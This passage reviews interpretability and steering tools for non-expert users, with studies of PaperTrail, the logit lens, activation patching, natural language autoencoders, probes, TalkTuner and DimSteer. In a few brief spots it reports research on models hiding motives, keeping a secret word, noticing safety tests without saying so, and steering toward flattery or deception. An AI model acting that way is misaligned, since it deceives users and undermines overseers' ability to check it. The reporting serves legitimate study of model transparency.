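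Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary display of source passages for another. Each task was to improve a model-written draft of about 300 words on Mars exploration. The participants were experts in their fields and most used chatbots often, so they are a poor guide to how the general public would react.

| Measure | Source passages | PaperTrail |
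|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to the draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell significantly, but participants changed the draft no more than before. More than half mentioned a lack of time. They had about 20 minutes per task, and the program took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I didn't believe everything it was telling me was accurate", but considered it close enough for the task. The similarity score counts changed words, so someone who corrected one crucial number would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. The study therefore can't show whether PaperTrail helped anyone find a mistake.

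When a source does not support a claim, PaperTrail can leave the claim unmatched and flag evidence in the answer that differs greatly from the papers. If an answer states that a Mars base would house 36 people and the figure in the paper is 50, the two sentences are so similar that the flag would probably not appear, and the user would have to rely on the model to detect the mismatch. An unmatched claim is not necessarily wrong, because the program may have failed to extract the relevant claim.

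In an ordinary chatbot, users have to open the link to find out whether the source matches the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they could expose a wrong answer. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected answers that conflicted with the sources. But Kim and colleagues also cite work showing that AI search tools often make statements their sources don't support, and that chatbots sometimes invent sources. Users who don't open such links can't tell them from good ones, and may trust an answer more because it includes links.

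A source can also support a wrong claim. If the shop's page gives a limit of 55 gallons, Maria will find that figure when she opens the link, and a program like PaperTrail would count the claim as supported. To find the error, she would have to notice that the page belongs to a shop and look for the state's rules.

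## Tools that show non-experts what happens inside the model

The explanations, confidence statements and links that Maria sees are all output. Other tools show part of the computation behind an answer. They come from interpretability research, which studies how the numbers inside a network lead to what it writes. Researchers built most of these tools for one another. Most need access to a model's activations, so Maria could not use them on a chatbot like ChatGPT. But researchers have adapted some of the tools for people without training and tested them with such users.

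### Highlighting the words that mattered

Word attribution scores each word in a prompt by how much it affected the output, and the screen shows higher-scoring words in a stronger colour. The simplest version, occlusion, removes one word at a time and measures how the output changes. Suppose Maria writes that she has a balcony and asks how much rainwater she can store, and the model gives "55" a probability of 60%. Without "balcony" the probability falls to 20%, and without "rainwater" it falls to 50%. The scores are 40 and 10 percentage points, so "balcony" gets the stronger colour. Another method, integrated gradients, calculates scores from how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes gradually from blank to the full text. Some displays instead colour words by attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),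 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount a long dispute over whether those weights explain anything.

The highlight on "balcony" might lead Maria to suspect that the model guessed wrong about her, but it would not show her how the model used the word.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested whether highlighting parts of a text helps people catch an AI's wrong answers. They gave 136 people, recruited online, eight questions about short passages, each with an answer presented as an AI's. Half the answers were wrong. Depending on the group, the passage came with highlights calculated from a model, highlights made by other people, a written explanation or no help. Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the machine ones, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged the answers.

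Integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw those highlights were best at judging the answers. Some groups had only about 15 members, so that ranking may be due to chance. Across the study, people who trusted the AI more and liked the explanations more tended to do worse. Suspicion may have helped only because half the answers were wrong. But Pafla and colleagues also suggest that highlights could mislead readers, who may accept a wrong answer because the coloured words match the ones they would have picked themselves.

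People can't do this when they have no idea which parts of the input should matter. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created such a case with wavy lines instead of words. Their 200 participants all had a university degree, and about two thirds reported no technical background. A simulated AI put each line in class A if it had a peak at a certain place and in class B if it had a valley there. The lines also had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlight to find the right place. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback. Because the AI was simulated, the researchers could set exactly how much of the right place each highlight covered.

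| Overlap of the highlight with the right place | Decisions predicted correctly (chance = 50%) | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even perfect highlights helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. When those 23 were asked what pattern the AI used, 12 named the right rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 gave none. Some of the nine may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words. Any who did believe a wrong rule could try to fix the wrong thing, even though they predicted the AI's decisions well.

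Participants' sense of their own understanding was unreliable. With 55% overlap, they predicted barely better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With perfect highlights, 59% agreed. Lines on a chart are very different from prompts, but highlighted words have the same limitation. They show where a model drew information from, but not how the model used it.

### Reading each layer as words

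Highlights link the input to the output and skip the layers between them. The logit lens shows those layers. Normally a model turns only its last activation into scores for the next token, by multiplying the activation by a large table of numbers. The logit lens applies the same table to the earlier layers:

scores at layer *l* = *W* × *h*<sub>*l*</sub>

Here *h*<sub>*l*</sub> is the activation at layer *l*, and *W* is the table, with one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring token at each layer is roughly the word the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

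In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that displays these words in a grid, with a row for each prompt token and a column for each layer. Before designing it, they tried the logit lens with 13 philosophy graduate students who had no background in AI research. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers and typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several layers, but the top prediction in the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

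The logit lens supports only the conclusion that the activations at those layers contained something close to "steward", not that the model thought of a steward and then changed its mind. Later layers can overwrite such information without using it, and a model can rely on information that never appears as a top word. The student did not know how to generalise from one prompt to the model's overall behaviour. Several students asked for a way to test whether the model used what they were seeing.

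### Swapping one activation between two prompts

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects a model's answer. It needs two prompts that differ as little as possible but produce different answers. The user runs both, then reruns one with a single activation copied from the other. The example in PatchLens uses Llama-3.1-70B, a downloadable model from Meta.

| Run | Prompt | What changes | Next word |
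|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Nothing | Paris |
| Target | The Colosseum is in the city of | Nothing | Rome |
| Patched | The Colosseum is in the city of | At layer 20, the activation for "Tower" replaces the one for the end of "Colosseum" | Paris |

At layer 20, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the activation at "Tower". The user drags that cell of the grid onto the last piece of "Colosseum" in the same column. The model recalculates everything that depends on the new activation and now answers "Paris". Nothing else changed between the second run and the third, so the swapped activation must have caused the different answer.

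This conclusion applies only to one location in the model and one pair of prompts. The model may also store the information elsewhere, and layer 20 may not matter for other landmarks. Researchers therefore repeat the swap across many layers, positions and prompts. A swap that changes nothing is harder for a beginner to interpret, because the information might be somewhere else, the prompts might be badly chosen or the tool might have failed.

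The method also suits few everyday questions, because it works best when the answer is a single predictable token. Maria would learn more about whether her balcony mattered by deleting the sentence about it and asking again several times.

### What people learned from PatchLens

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular browser tool that shows the parts of a small language model, GPT-2, and how text passes through them. This was a demanding comparison because an earlier study had found that people learned more from Transformer Explainer than from blog posts or videos. The 61 participants had no formal background in AI but were at least moderately interested in how it works, and most used AI several times a week. Each participant completed a guided session with one of the tools, then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce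 text.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Own ability to explain the material (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 people | 1 person |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the tool | 34% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |

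The difference in knowledge scores was inconclusive. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so Transformer Explainer may well have taught more, and PatchLens is unlikely to have had a large advantage. A quarter of the gap came from one question about the model's "weights", a word that the PatchLens lessons didn't use. Participants took the test only after the session, so how much either group learned is unknown.

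The difference in prompts is much larger, though the design of the tools explains part of it. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its lessons invite people to try one of their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a finished example. But the PatchLens lessons also supplied 18 ready-made prompts, and many people went beyond these by putting their own content into the form of a lesson prompt. One lesson shows that the model has no access to earlier conversations, and a participant tested this with "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Non-experts seldom try small controlled experiments like this when they are fixing a chatbot. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the lack of a pattern to vary may hold people back more than unwillingness to test.

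Both tools scored below the usual benchmark for acceptable usability, and one participant wrote of the patching feature, "I don't think I got it to work".

PatchLens users scored lowest on three topics that are among the most important for judging a chatbot's answers: how examples in a prompt work, how a confident answer differs from a correct one, and how generating an answer differs from looking it up. One question asked what it means when a model writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. Participants' ratings of their own understanding also exceeded their scores by the most on these topics. Each topic had only one or two questions, so these results are concerning but not firm.

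In an earlier experiment, people also became more confident without scoring better. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, gave 605 US adults an interactive lesson on one of four AI topics, the same lesson as a PDF, or no lesson. In the interactive lesson on language models, readers hid a word in a sentence and watched the model's guesses change as they edited the words around it. Scores on this topic fell in all three groups between the first and second tests, but people who took the interactive lesson raised their rating of their own AI literacy from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5.

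The lesson probably did no harm. Scores also fell among people who had no lesson, which suggests that the second set of questions was harder. The questions also asked about risks and remedies in real incidents, and a lesson on how a model fills in a blank may not help people answer those. Zhao and colleagues suspect that language models are less intuitive than topics such as fairness. Lincroft and colleagues think the cause may be how the lesson represented the model, but they didn't test people before their own session, so they can't show that PatchLens did better.

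None of these tests measured whether people later accept fewer wrong answers from a chatbot. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting studies on whether ordinary lessons help. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people adopting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of its right ones. Clerc and colleagues (2026) found that students reworded their questions better and judged answers more accurately after a two-hour workshop. Practice in questioning a model's answers may therefore be more useful than knowing how it predicts tokens, but two studies of different lessons are too little evidence to be sure.

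### ELIA: adding a written explanation to the charts

PatchLens leaves users to interpret the grid themselves, with some help from its lessons. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, have a second AI model write the interpretation. Their web application, ELIA, analyses a downloadable model called OLMo-2 in three ways. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the analyses show the following:

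- **Word attribution** gives "France" the highest score.
- **Function vectors** indicate what kind of task the model's activation resembles. ELIA averages the activations for several example prompts of each kind, then finds the averages closest to the user's prompt. Here, "country capitals" is among the closest.
- **Circuit tracing** uses a smaller network to break the activations into simpler patterns, labels each one and draws how they affect one another from layer to layer. In this case, patterns for grammar and country-related words lead to patterns for geographical knowledge.

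The second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives each chart with a summary of its data and describes it in plain language. To check the description, ELIA has the same model list the factual claims in it, then uses ordinary code to compare claims about numbers with the data. The model judges whether the data make looser claims plausible, such as the claim that early layers handle grammar. In a benchmark, 628 of 667 claims passed (94%), with rates from 86.8% to 100% depending on the chart.

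A claim can pass ELIA's check and still go beyond the data. One description said that the word "The" had an average score of 0.16 and played a significant part because it "set the formal tone". ELIA marked the claim as verified because the score was above a threshold, although the data contained nothing about tone. The check also does not test whether the analysis itself is accurate, so a description can match a chart perfectly even if the chart misrepresents the model.

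Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 computer science undergraduates, most of them novices or intermediate users of language models. After using each page, the students answered three multiple-choice questions about it. Novices got 95% right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the generated explanations helped close the knowledge gap between novices and experts.

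The high scores are weak evidence that the explanations helped, because no one answered the questions without them. The questions may have been easy, or the charts may have been clear enough alone. Students also often asked the person running the session for help, which may have raised their scores. Showing half the students the charts without the explanations would have separated these possibilities. However, when almost everyone scores close to 100%, a test can't show a difference between groups even if one exists.

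The lack of a significant correlation between experience and understanding is no stronger as evidence. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed a moderate one. The result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.2, a slight negative link, to 0.7, a strong positive one. All the participants were also studying computer science, so even a convincing result would have been weak evidence about someone like Maria.

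The students liked charts they could explore, but found the word-attribution heatmap confusing and rated its ease of use at only 3 out of 5. The heatmap was the simplest of the three analyses, which suggests that a simple method can still produce a confusing display.

### Turning an activation into a description

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences, so the reader needs no chart. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the details. It uses three copies of one language model:

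1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers copy one of its activations.
2. The verbaliser receives this activation in place of a word and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the verbaliser and reconstructor when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The researchers measure success as

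1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average of all activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a good deal of each activation passed through the description and some was lost.

This check rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, even if they are false or unreadable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage that, the researchers first trained them on ordinary summaries written by Claude. They later found that paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that its ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

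Better evidence comes from using the descriptions to change or predict what a model does. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written anything. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The next line tended to end in "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time and some lines were garbled.

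In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had treated the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to a cause that nobody could have identified from the conversation alone: faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

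The researchers also had an AI agent investigate a model that they had trained to have a hidden motive. According to Anthropic, when the agent had no access to the training data, it found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one. The autoencoder clearly helped, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. One description referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another named a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned, although the text was about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often right than statements about details such as names and quotations. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to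 be true. More training did not make false statements less common.

Anthropic notes that researchers can easily catch invented details about the text by looking at it. Chatbot users often couldn't do this, because they don't see the whole context. If a description said that the model was relying on a shop's page, Maria might be unable to check whether the context contained one. Statements about the model's reasoning are even harder to check, including for researchers. The verbaliser is itself a language model and may add inferences that were never in the activation.

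Activation oracles have a similar weakness, but their format would suit Maria better because she could ask them questions in ordinary language. Anthropic described them in 2025 as language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, whereas a probe detects only the one property it was trained for. In one test, the researchers had trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They gave the oracle the model's activation from the point where its reply begins and asked, "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four such tests.

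An oracle may also infer an answer that the first model never reached. For example, a model might encode several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, and the oracle might infer it from those facts. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording shifted the scores by about 10%. An oracle can guess from a leading question such as "Did you use a shop's website?", whereas an autoencoder describes the activation without being prompted about shops.

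### Who uses these descriptions now

Researchers are the main users of natural language autoencoders. Anthropic used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, including for signs that the models had detected a safety test without mentioning it in their output. The company has published its code and trained autoencoders for several downloadable models, and anyone can try a demonstration on the website Neuronpedia. The computation required limits wider use, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

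No one appears to have published a test of these descriptions with lay users. In the evaluations by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the readers were AI graders, AI agents and the researchers themselves, who knew to look for recurring themes and distrust details. Lay readers might overlook the themes and trust the details, since a quotation or a name makes a description sound well informed. Researchers could test this by planting a known cause of a model's behaviour, showing lay users the description and recording whether they identify the cause or repeat an invented detail.

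## Dashboards and sliders that change the model's internal state

A display of a model's activations might show Maria that the model represents her as having no garden, but she would still have to correct it, usually by typing. Some researchers have built displays with controls that both explain the model's behaviour and change it. Maria would see a bar for "has a garden" and drag it up.

### Explanatory debugging

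The idea predates today's chatbots. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) proposed that a system should explain each prediction and let users correct the system by editing the explanation. The paper's program, EluciDebug, looked like an email inbox and sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. A bar chart showed how strongly each word counted towards each folder. "Canadian" counted about twice as much towards hockey as towards baseball, and a user who disagreed could drag its bar down.

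The program followed seven principles:

| Principle | What EluciDebug did |
|---|---|
| Be accurate | Showed the words and folder sizes that really determined each prediction |
| Be complete | Listed every word the program could use |
| Don't overwhelm | Started with only ten words |
| Let users act on the explanation | Let them add words, remove words and drag bars |
| Make changes reversible | Offered unlimited undo |
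| Always honour feedback | Kept the user's adjustments at the same relative strength as more messages arrived |
| Show small changes | Marked each rise or fall in confidence with an arrow |

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. The program had learned from only ten messages, and participants had 30 minutes to improve it. Forty used the full version, and the other 37 used one without explanations, which they could correct only by putting messages in the right folder.

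The EluciDebug group scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the program worked, compared with 10.4 for the others. Part of this advantage may be because only the EluciDebug group could consult a chart of important words during the test. Each of their corrections also improved the sorting about twice as much as the others' did. At the end, their programs scored 0.85 on F1, a measure of sorting accuracy from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 for the others.

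In one comparison, plain sorting scored higher than EluciDebug. Participants without explanations had sorted 182 messages on average, compared with 47 in the EluciDebug group. When the researchers retrained both groups' programs on every word in those messages, plain sorting scored 0.94 and EluciDebug 0.87. Editing an explanation therefore helped most when there were few examples.

EluciDebug's explanations could be accurate, complete and brief because the system was little more than a list of words. A language model has billions of weights, so no display of it could be all three. Existing dashboards for language models show a few properties that researchers can read from the model's activations.

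### Probes and activation steering

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from an activation. To build one for "has a garden", researchers would collect activations from chats with users who have a garden and users who don't, then train the probe to tell them apart. It calculates

*p* = σ(*θ* · *x*), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Here *x* is the activation and *θ* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

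Activation steering adds a direction to the activation while the model writes:

*x*′ = *x* + *N* × *v*

where *v* is a direction of length 1 and *N* sets the strength. Negative values of *N* push the opposite way. The direction can be the probe's own weights, scaled to length 1.

Suppose an activation has three numbers instead of thousands and the probe's weights are (2, 1, 2). The weight vector has Euclidean length 3, so dividing by 3 gives *v* = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). With *N* = 1.5, steering adds (1, 0.5, 1) to the activation.

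| | Activation | *θ* · *x* | Probability of "has a garden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (−1, 1, −0.5) | −2 | 12% |
| After steering | (0, 1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 92% |

Moving an activation along the probe's direction always raises the probe's reading. The effect on the chatbot's answer depends on how the later layers use that direction, so researchers have to generate answers and compare them to see whether the chatbot now tells Maria about two barrels.

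### TalkTuner: a dashboard of the model's guesses about the user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe TalkTuner, a dashboard they built and tested with users. Earlier proposals for such a dashboard had not been built and tested with users. TalkTuner sits beside a chat with LLaMa2Chat-13B, a downloadable 2023 model from Meta. Bars labelled with percentages show what the model appears to assume about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can pin an attribute at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

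Chen and colleagues needed chats with users whose attributes were known to train the probes, so they had language models invent about 13,900 chats by playing users of a given age, gender, education or status. They then ended each chat with the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained a probe on the activation at the last word. On invented chats held out of training, the probes identified the attribute correctly 94% to 98% of the time.

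For steering, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the activation at the end of the user's message, because these probes changed the model's answers more reliably. The dashboard therefore reads one direction and changes another, although the user sees a single bar. In EluciDebug, the controls changed the same values that the explanations showed.

To test the steering, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question under two opposite settings, and the researchers had GPT-4 match the answers to the settings. It was right for 93% of the gender questions, 97% of the socioeconomic status questions, and all of the age and education questions, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With the first set of probes, the rates ranged from 80% to 93%.

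A change that GPT-4 can recognise may not be an improvement. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

### What people found with TalkTuner

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. All had a university degree, nine had doctorates, and most came from science or technology. They tried a plain chat, the dashboard without controls and the dashboard with controls.

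After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time. All 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women, so a display reading "adult, female, college-educated" for everyone would have been right more often, at least 82% of the time. Over all turns, the dashboard was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), although 19 people are too few to show how large that gap would be elsewhere.

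Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which the dashboard was wrong about the user but still helped explain an answer. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model assumed he was a woman. To diagnose a bad answer, a user needs a dashboard that accurately shows the model's assumptions, even when they are false.

Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. The man who had been offered dresses asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives. When he moved the setting for his socioeconomic status towards low, the chatbot planned an eight-day trip. The researchers had not anticipated this kind of bias. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One of them, a woman, said that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

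Her experience shows a difficulty with correcting a model this way, because an accurate picture of the user can lead to a worse answer. Someone with little money may want cheaper hotels but not a shorter holiday, and a single bar for socioeconomic status can't separate the two. By contrast, an accurate picture would have helped the man who was offered dresses, since he would have welcomed conventional menswear.

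Participants strongly wanted to see the model's guesses about them (6.11 out of 7) and to have the controls (6.00). The study did not measure whether their plans improved or whether they accepted fewer wrong answers. Ten said they trusted the chatbot more when its guesses about them were correct. This is a risky basis for trust, because a model can guess someone's age correctly and still be wrong about flights.

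### Do the probes read the model or just the chat?

High probe accuracy does not prove that a model has formed a picture of its user. If a user writes about retirement and grandchildren, those words suggest an age, and a probe may succeed because the activations encode the words themselves. Chen and colleagues argue against this explanation, noting that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers.

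Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with what simpler inputs already reveal:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score a predictor can reach using simple inputs, such as the wording of the chat, and the ceiling is the best score possible using all available information. If the wording alone gives 95% and the ceiling is 100%, a probe that scores 97% has recovered two of the five remaining points. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on users' demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others. The high accuracy of TalkTuner's probes therefore doesn't settle whether the model infers anything about the user beyond what can be predicted from the wording.

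The steering results are better evidence that the directions matter, because changing them changed the answers. But steering can also produce behaviour that would not otherwise occur. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead traces a model's guesses about a user back to individual neurons. In one example, the user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym, and the model fills in a biographical box with fields such as gender. Because the box forces the model to state a guess, the example can't show how much such guesses affect ordinary advice.

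### Showing and setting a chatbot's character

Later tools deal with the chatbot's character and the user's preferences rather than the user's identity. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a chart for people writing instructions for their own chatbot. It uses the model's activations to predict how empathetic, flattering or toxic those instructions will make the chatbot. For each trait, the researchers had a small Llama model answer 40 questions under opposite instructions, such as to be caring or detached. They subtracted the average activations for one set of answers from those for the other to get a direction for the trait. The chart shows how far the activation at the end of the user's instructions points in that direction.

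In an online experiment, participants designed an emotional-support chatbot with or without the chart. Their estimates of the chatbot's traits differed from the chart's scores on 11 of 15 traits. The scores were based on the model's activations, not on what the chatbot wrote, so this difference does not prove that participants misjudged its behaviour. People who saw the chart trusted the chatbot more, but they revised their instructions no differently from people who did not see it. A display that raises trust without changing what people do may encourage overreliance.

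Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, let users set preferences such as budget or luxury gifts. They compared a plain chat with three ways of choosing the steering strength:

- The user moves a slider during the chat.
- The user chooses between pairs of sample answers before the chat, and the program settles on a strength.
- The program infers the strength from the user's reactions and displays it.

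Fourteen people tried all four chatbots. The steered chatbots' answers matched people's previously stated preferences better (a correlation of 0.44) than the plain chatbot's did (0.11). Choosing between sample answers gave the closest match (0.59), followed by the slider (0.46). People's ratings of satisfaction, sense of control and willingness to use the chatbot again did not differ significantly between the chatbots, though a study this small could have missed moderate differences. Bo and colleagues describe the plain chatbot as a relatively weak comparison because it didn't help people word their preferences.

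Typing and steering can work together. The program wrongly inferred from the sample answers that one participant strongly preferred budget gifts, and the participant got round the error by asking for "reputable or designer options" in the chat.

### DimSteer: sliders discovered from 30 drafts

In these tools, the researchers chose what each control would adjust. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, present a writing program that looks for suitable controls each time the user asks for a text:

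1. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 30 versions of the text.
2. The program averages the activations at one layer over each version, which gives 30 lists of numbers.
3. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds up to three directions along which these lists differ most.
4. A second model reads the versions at the two ends of each direction and gives it a name, such as "Formality".
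5. Each direction becomes a slider. When the user moves one, the model writes the draft again with that direction added.

The formula is a variant of the one above:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × (*α*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Here *h* is the activation, ‖*h*‖ is its length, and each *α* is the position of one slider, from −1.5 to 1.5. At 0.5, the program adds a vector half as long as the activation. At either end of the slider, the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the activation, which is a strong intervention.

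Sixteen people revised the same five drafts both with the sliders and by typing instructions. All had written prompts before, and 13 used AI writing tools every day, so they were already familiar with typing instructions.

| Measure | Typing | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Median workload (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Average time per draft | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Median rating of own success (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |
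| Preferred for own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

Every participant reported a lower workload with the sliders, but there was no reliable difference in how successful they felt (*p* = 0.513). No one else judged the drafts, so the study can't show which method produced better writing.

The sliders also showed people changes they had not thought of. Fifteen of the 16 participants disagreed that they would have asked for the same changes in a prompt. One wanted the description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't find the words, then recognised the idea in a slider called "Dissonance". The sliders therefore address part of the gulf of envisioning, in which users dislike a draft but can't say what it lacks.

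It is unclear whether DimSteer needs to analyse activations to suggest useful sliders. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared its slider names with names suggested by an ordinary chat model. They judged 81% of DimSteer's names and 84% of the chat model's useful. More of DimSteer's names were useful ideas that people had not anticipated (29% against 17%), but nobody tested the chat model's suggestions as working sliders.

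The discovered sliders also leave out many of the changes people want. In an earlier evaluation of the method, the two leading directions covered only about 44% of the style changes people asked for. DimSteer lets users type a name for a missing slider, and five participants did so. Others wanted to combine sliders with typed instructions, which the full program allows but the experiment discouraged.

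### Sliders that change more than their labels say

When asked whether DimSteer's sliders changed only what their labels described, participants gave a median agreement rating of 4.5 out of 7, which was not reliably above the midpoint. Thirteen of them used a view that marked the altered words. The view helps with a short message, but few people would check every altered sentence in a long report.

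Labels can also be wrong about the main effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines features, which are patterns that a smaller network finds in a model's activations. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts in which it is most active. One feature in a small Qwen model was labelled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements that the speaker is only an AI. Without steering, these disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity. Turning the feature up to its strongest setting removed them instead of adding more. At a middle setting, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those replies were fully coherent.

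The label described when the feature was active, which may not match what happens when someone turns it up. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) found the same mismatch in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* while looking for features that control personality. So they steered with each candidate at a range of strengths and kept only those whose effect on the output changed steadily with strength. Developers would need to run at least this test before labelling a slider.

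Several sliders can also interfere with one another. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) describes sliders for five personality traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. Each slider uses a probe trained on ordinary activations, but moving one slider changes the activations that the next one acts on. Combining several such sliders made the text incoherent before the personality had changed much.

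Their remedy is to train the sliders one after another. They train each new probe on a mix of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier sliders have shifted by random amounts. The resulting sliders could make a model more extraverted, less agreeable and more neurotic at the same time. GPT-4 judged this from replies of at most 20 tokens to a personality questionnaire, and no users tried the sliders.

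Testing each slider alone may not reveal such problems. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features one at a time, the model could still write a recipe and explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, the instructions began to fill with placeholder words. Automatic checks may miss the damage too. In some settings, the variety of words fell to a third of its normal level, but the usual checks for repetition didn't detect a problem.

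### Where prompting works better

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
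| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

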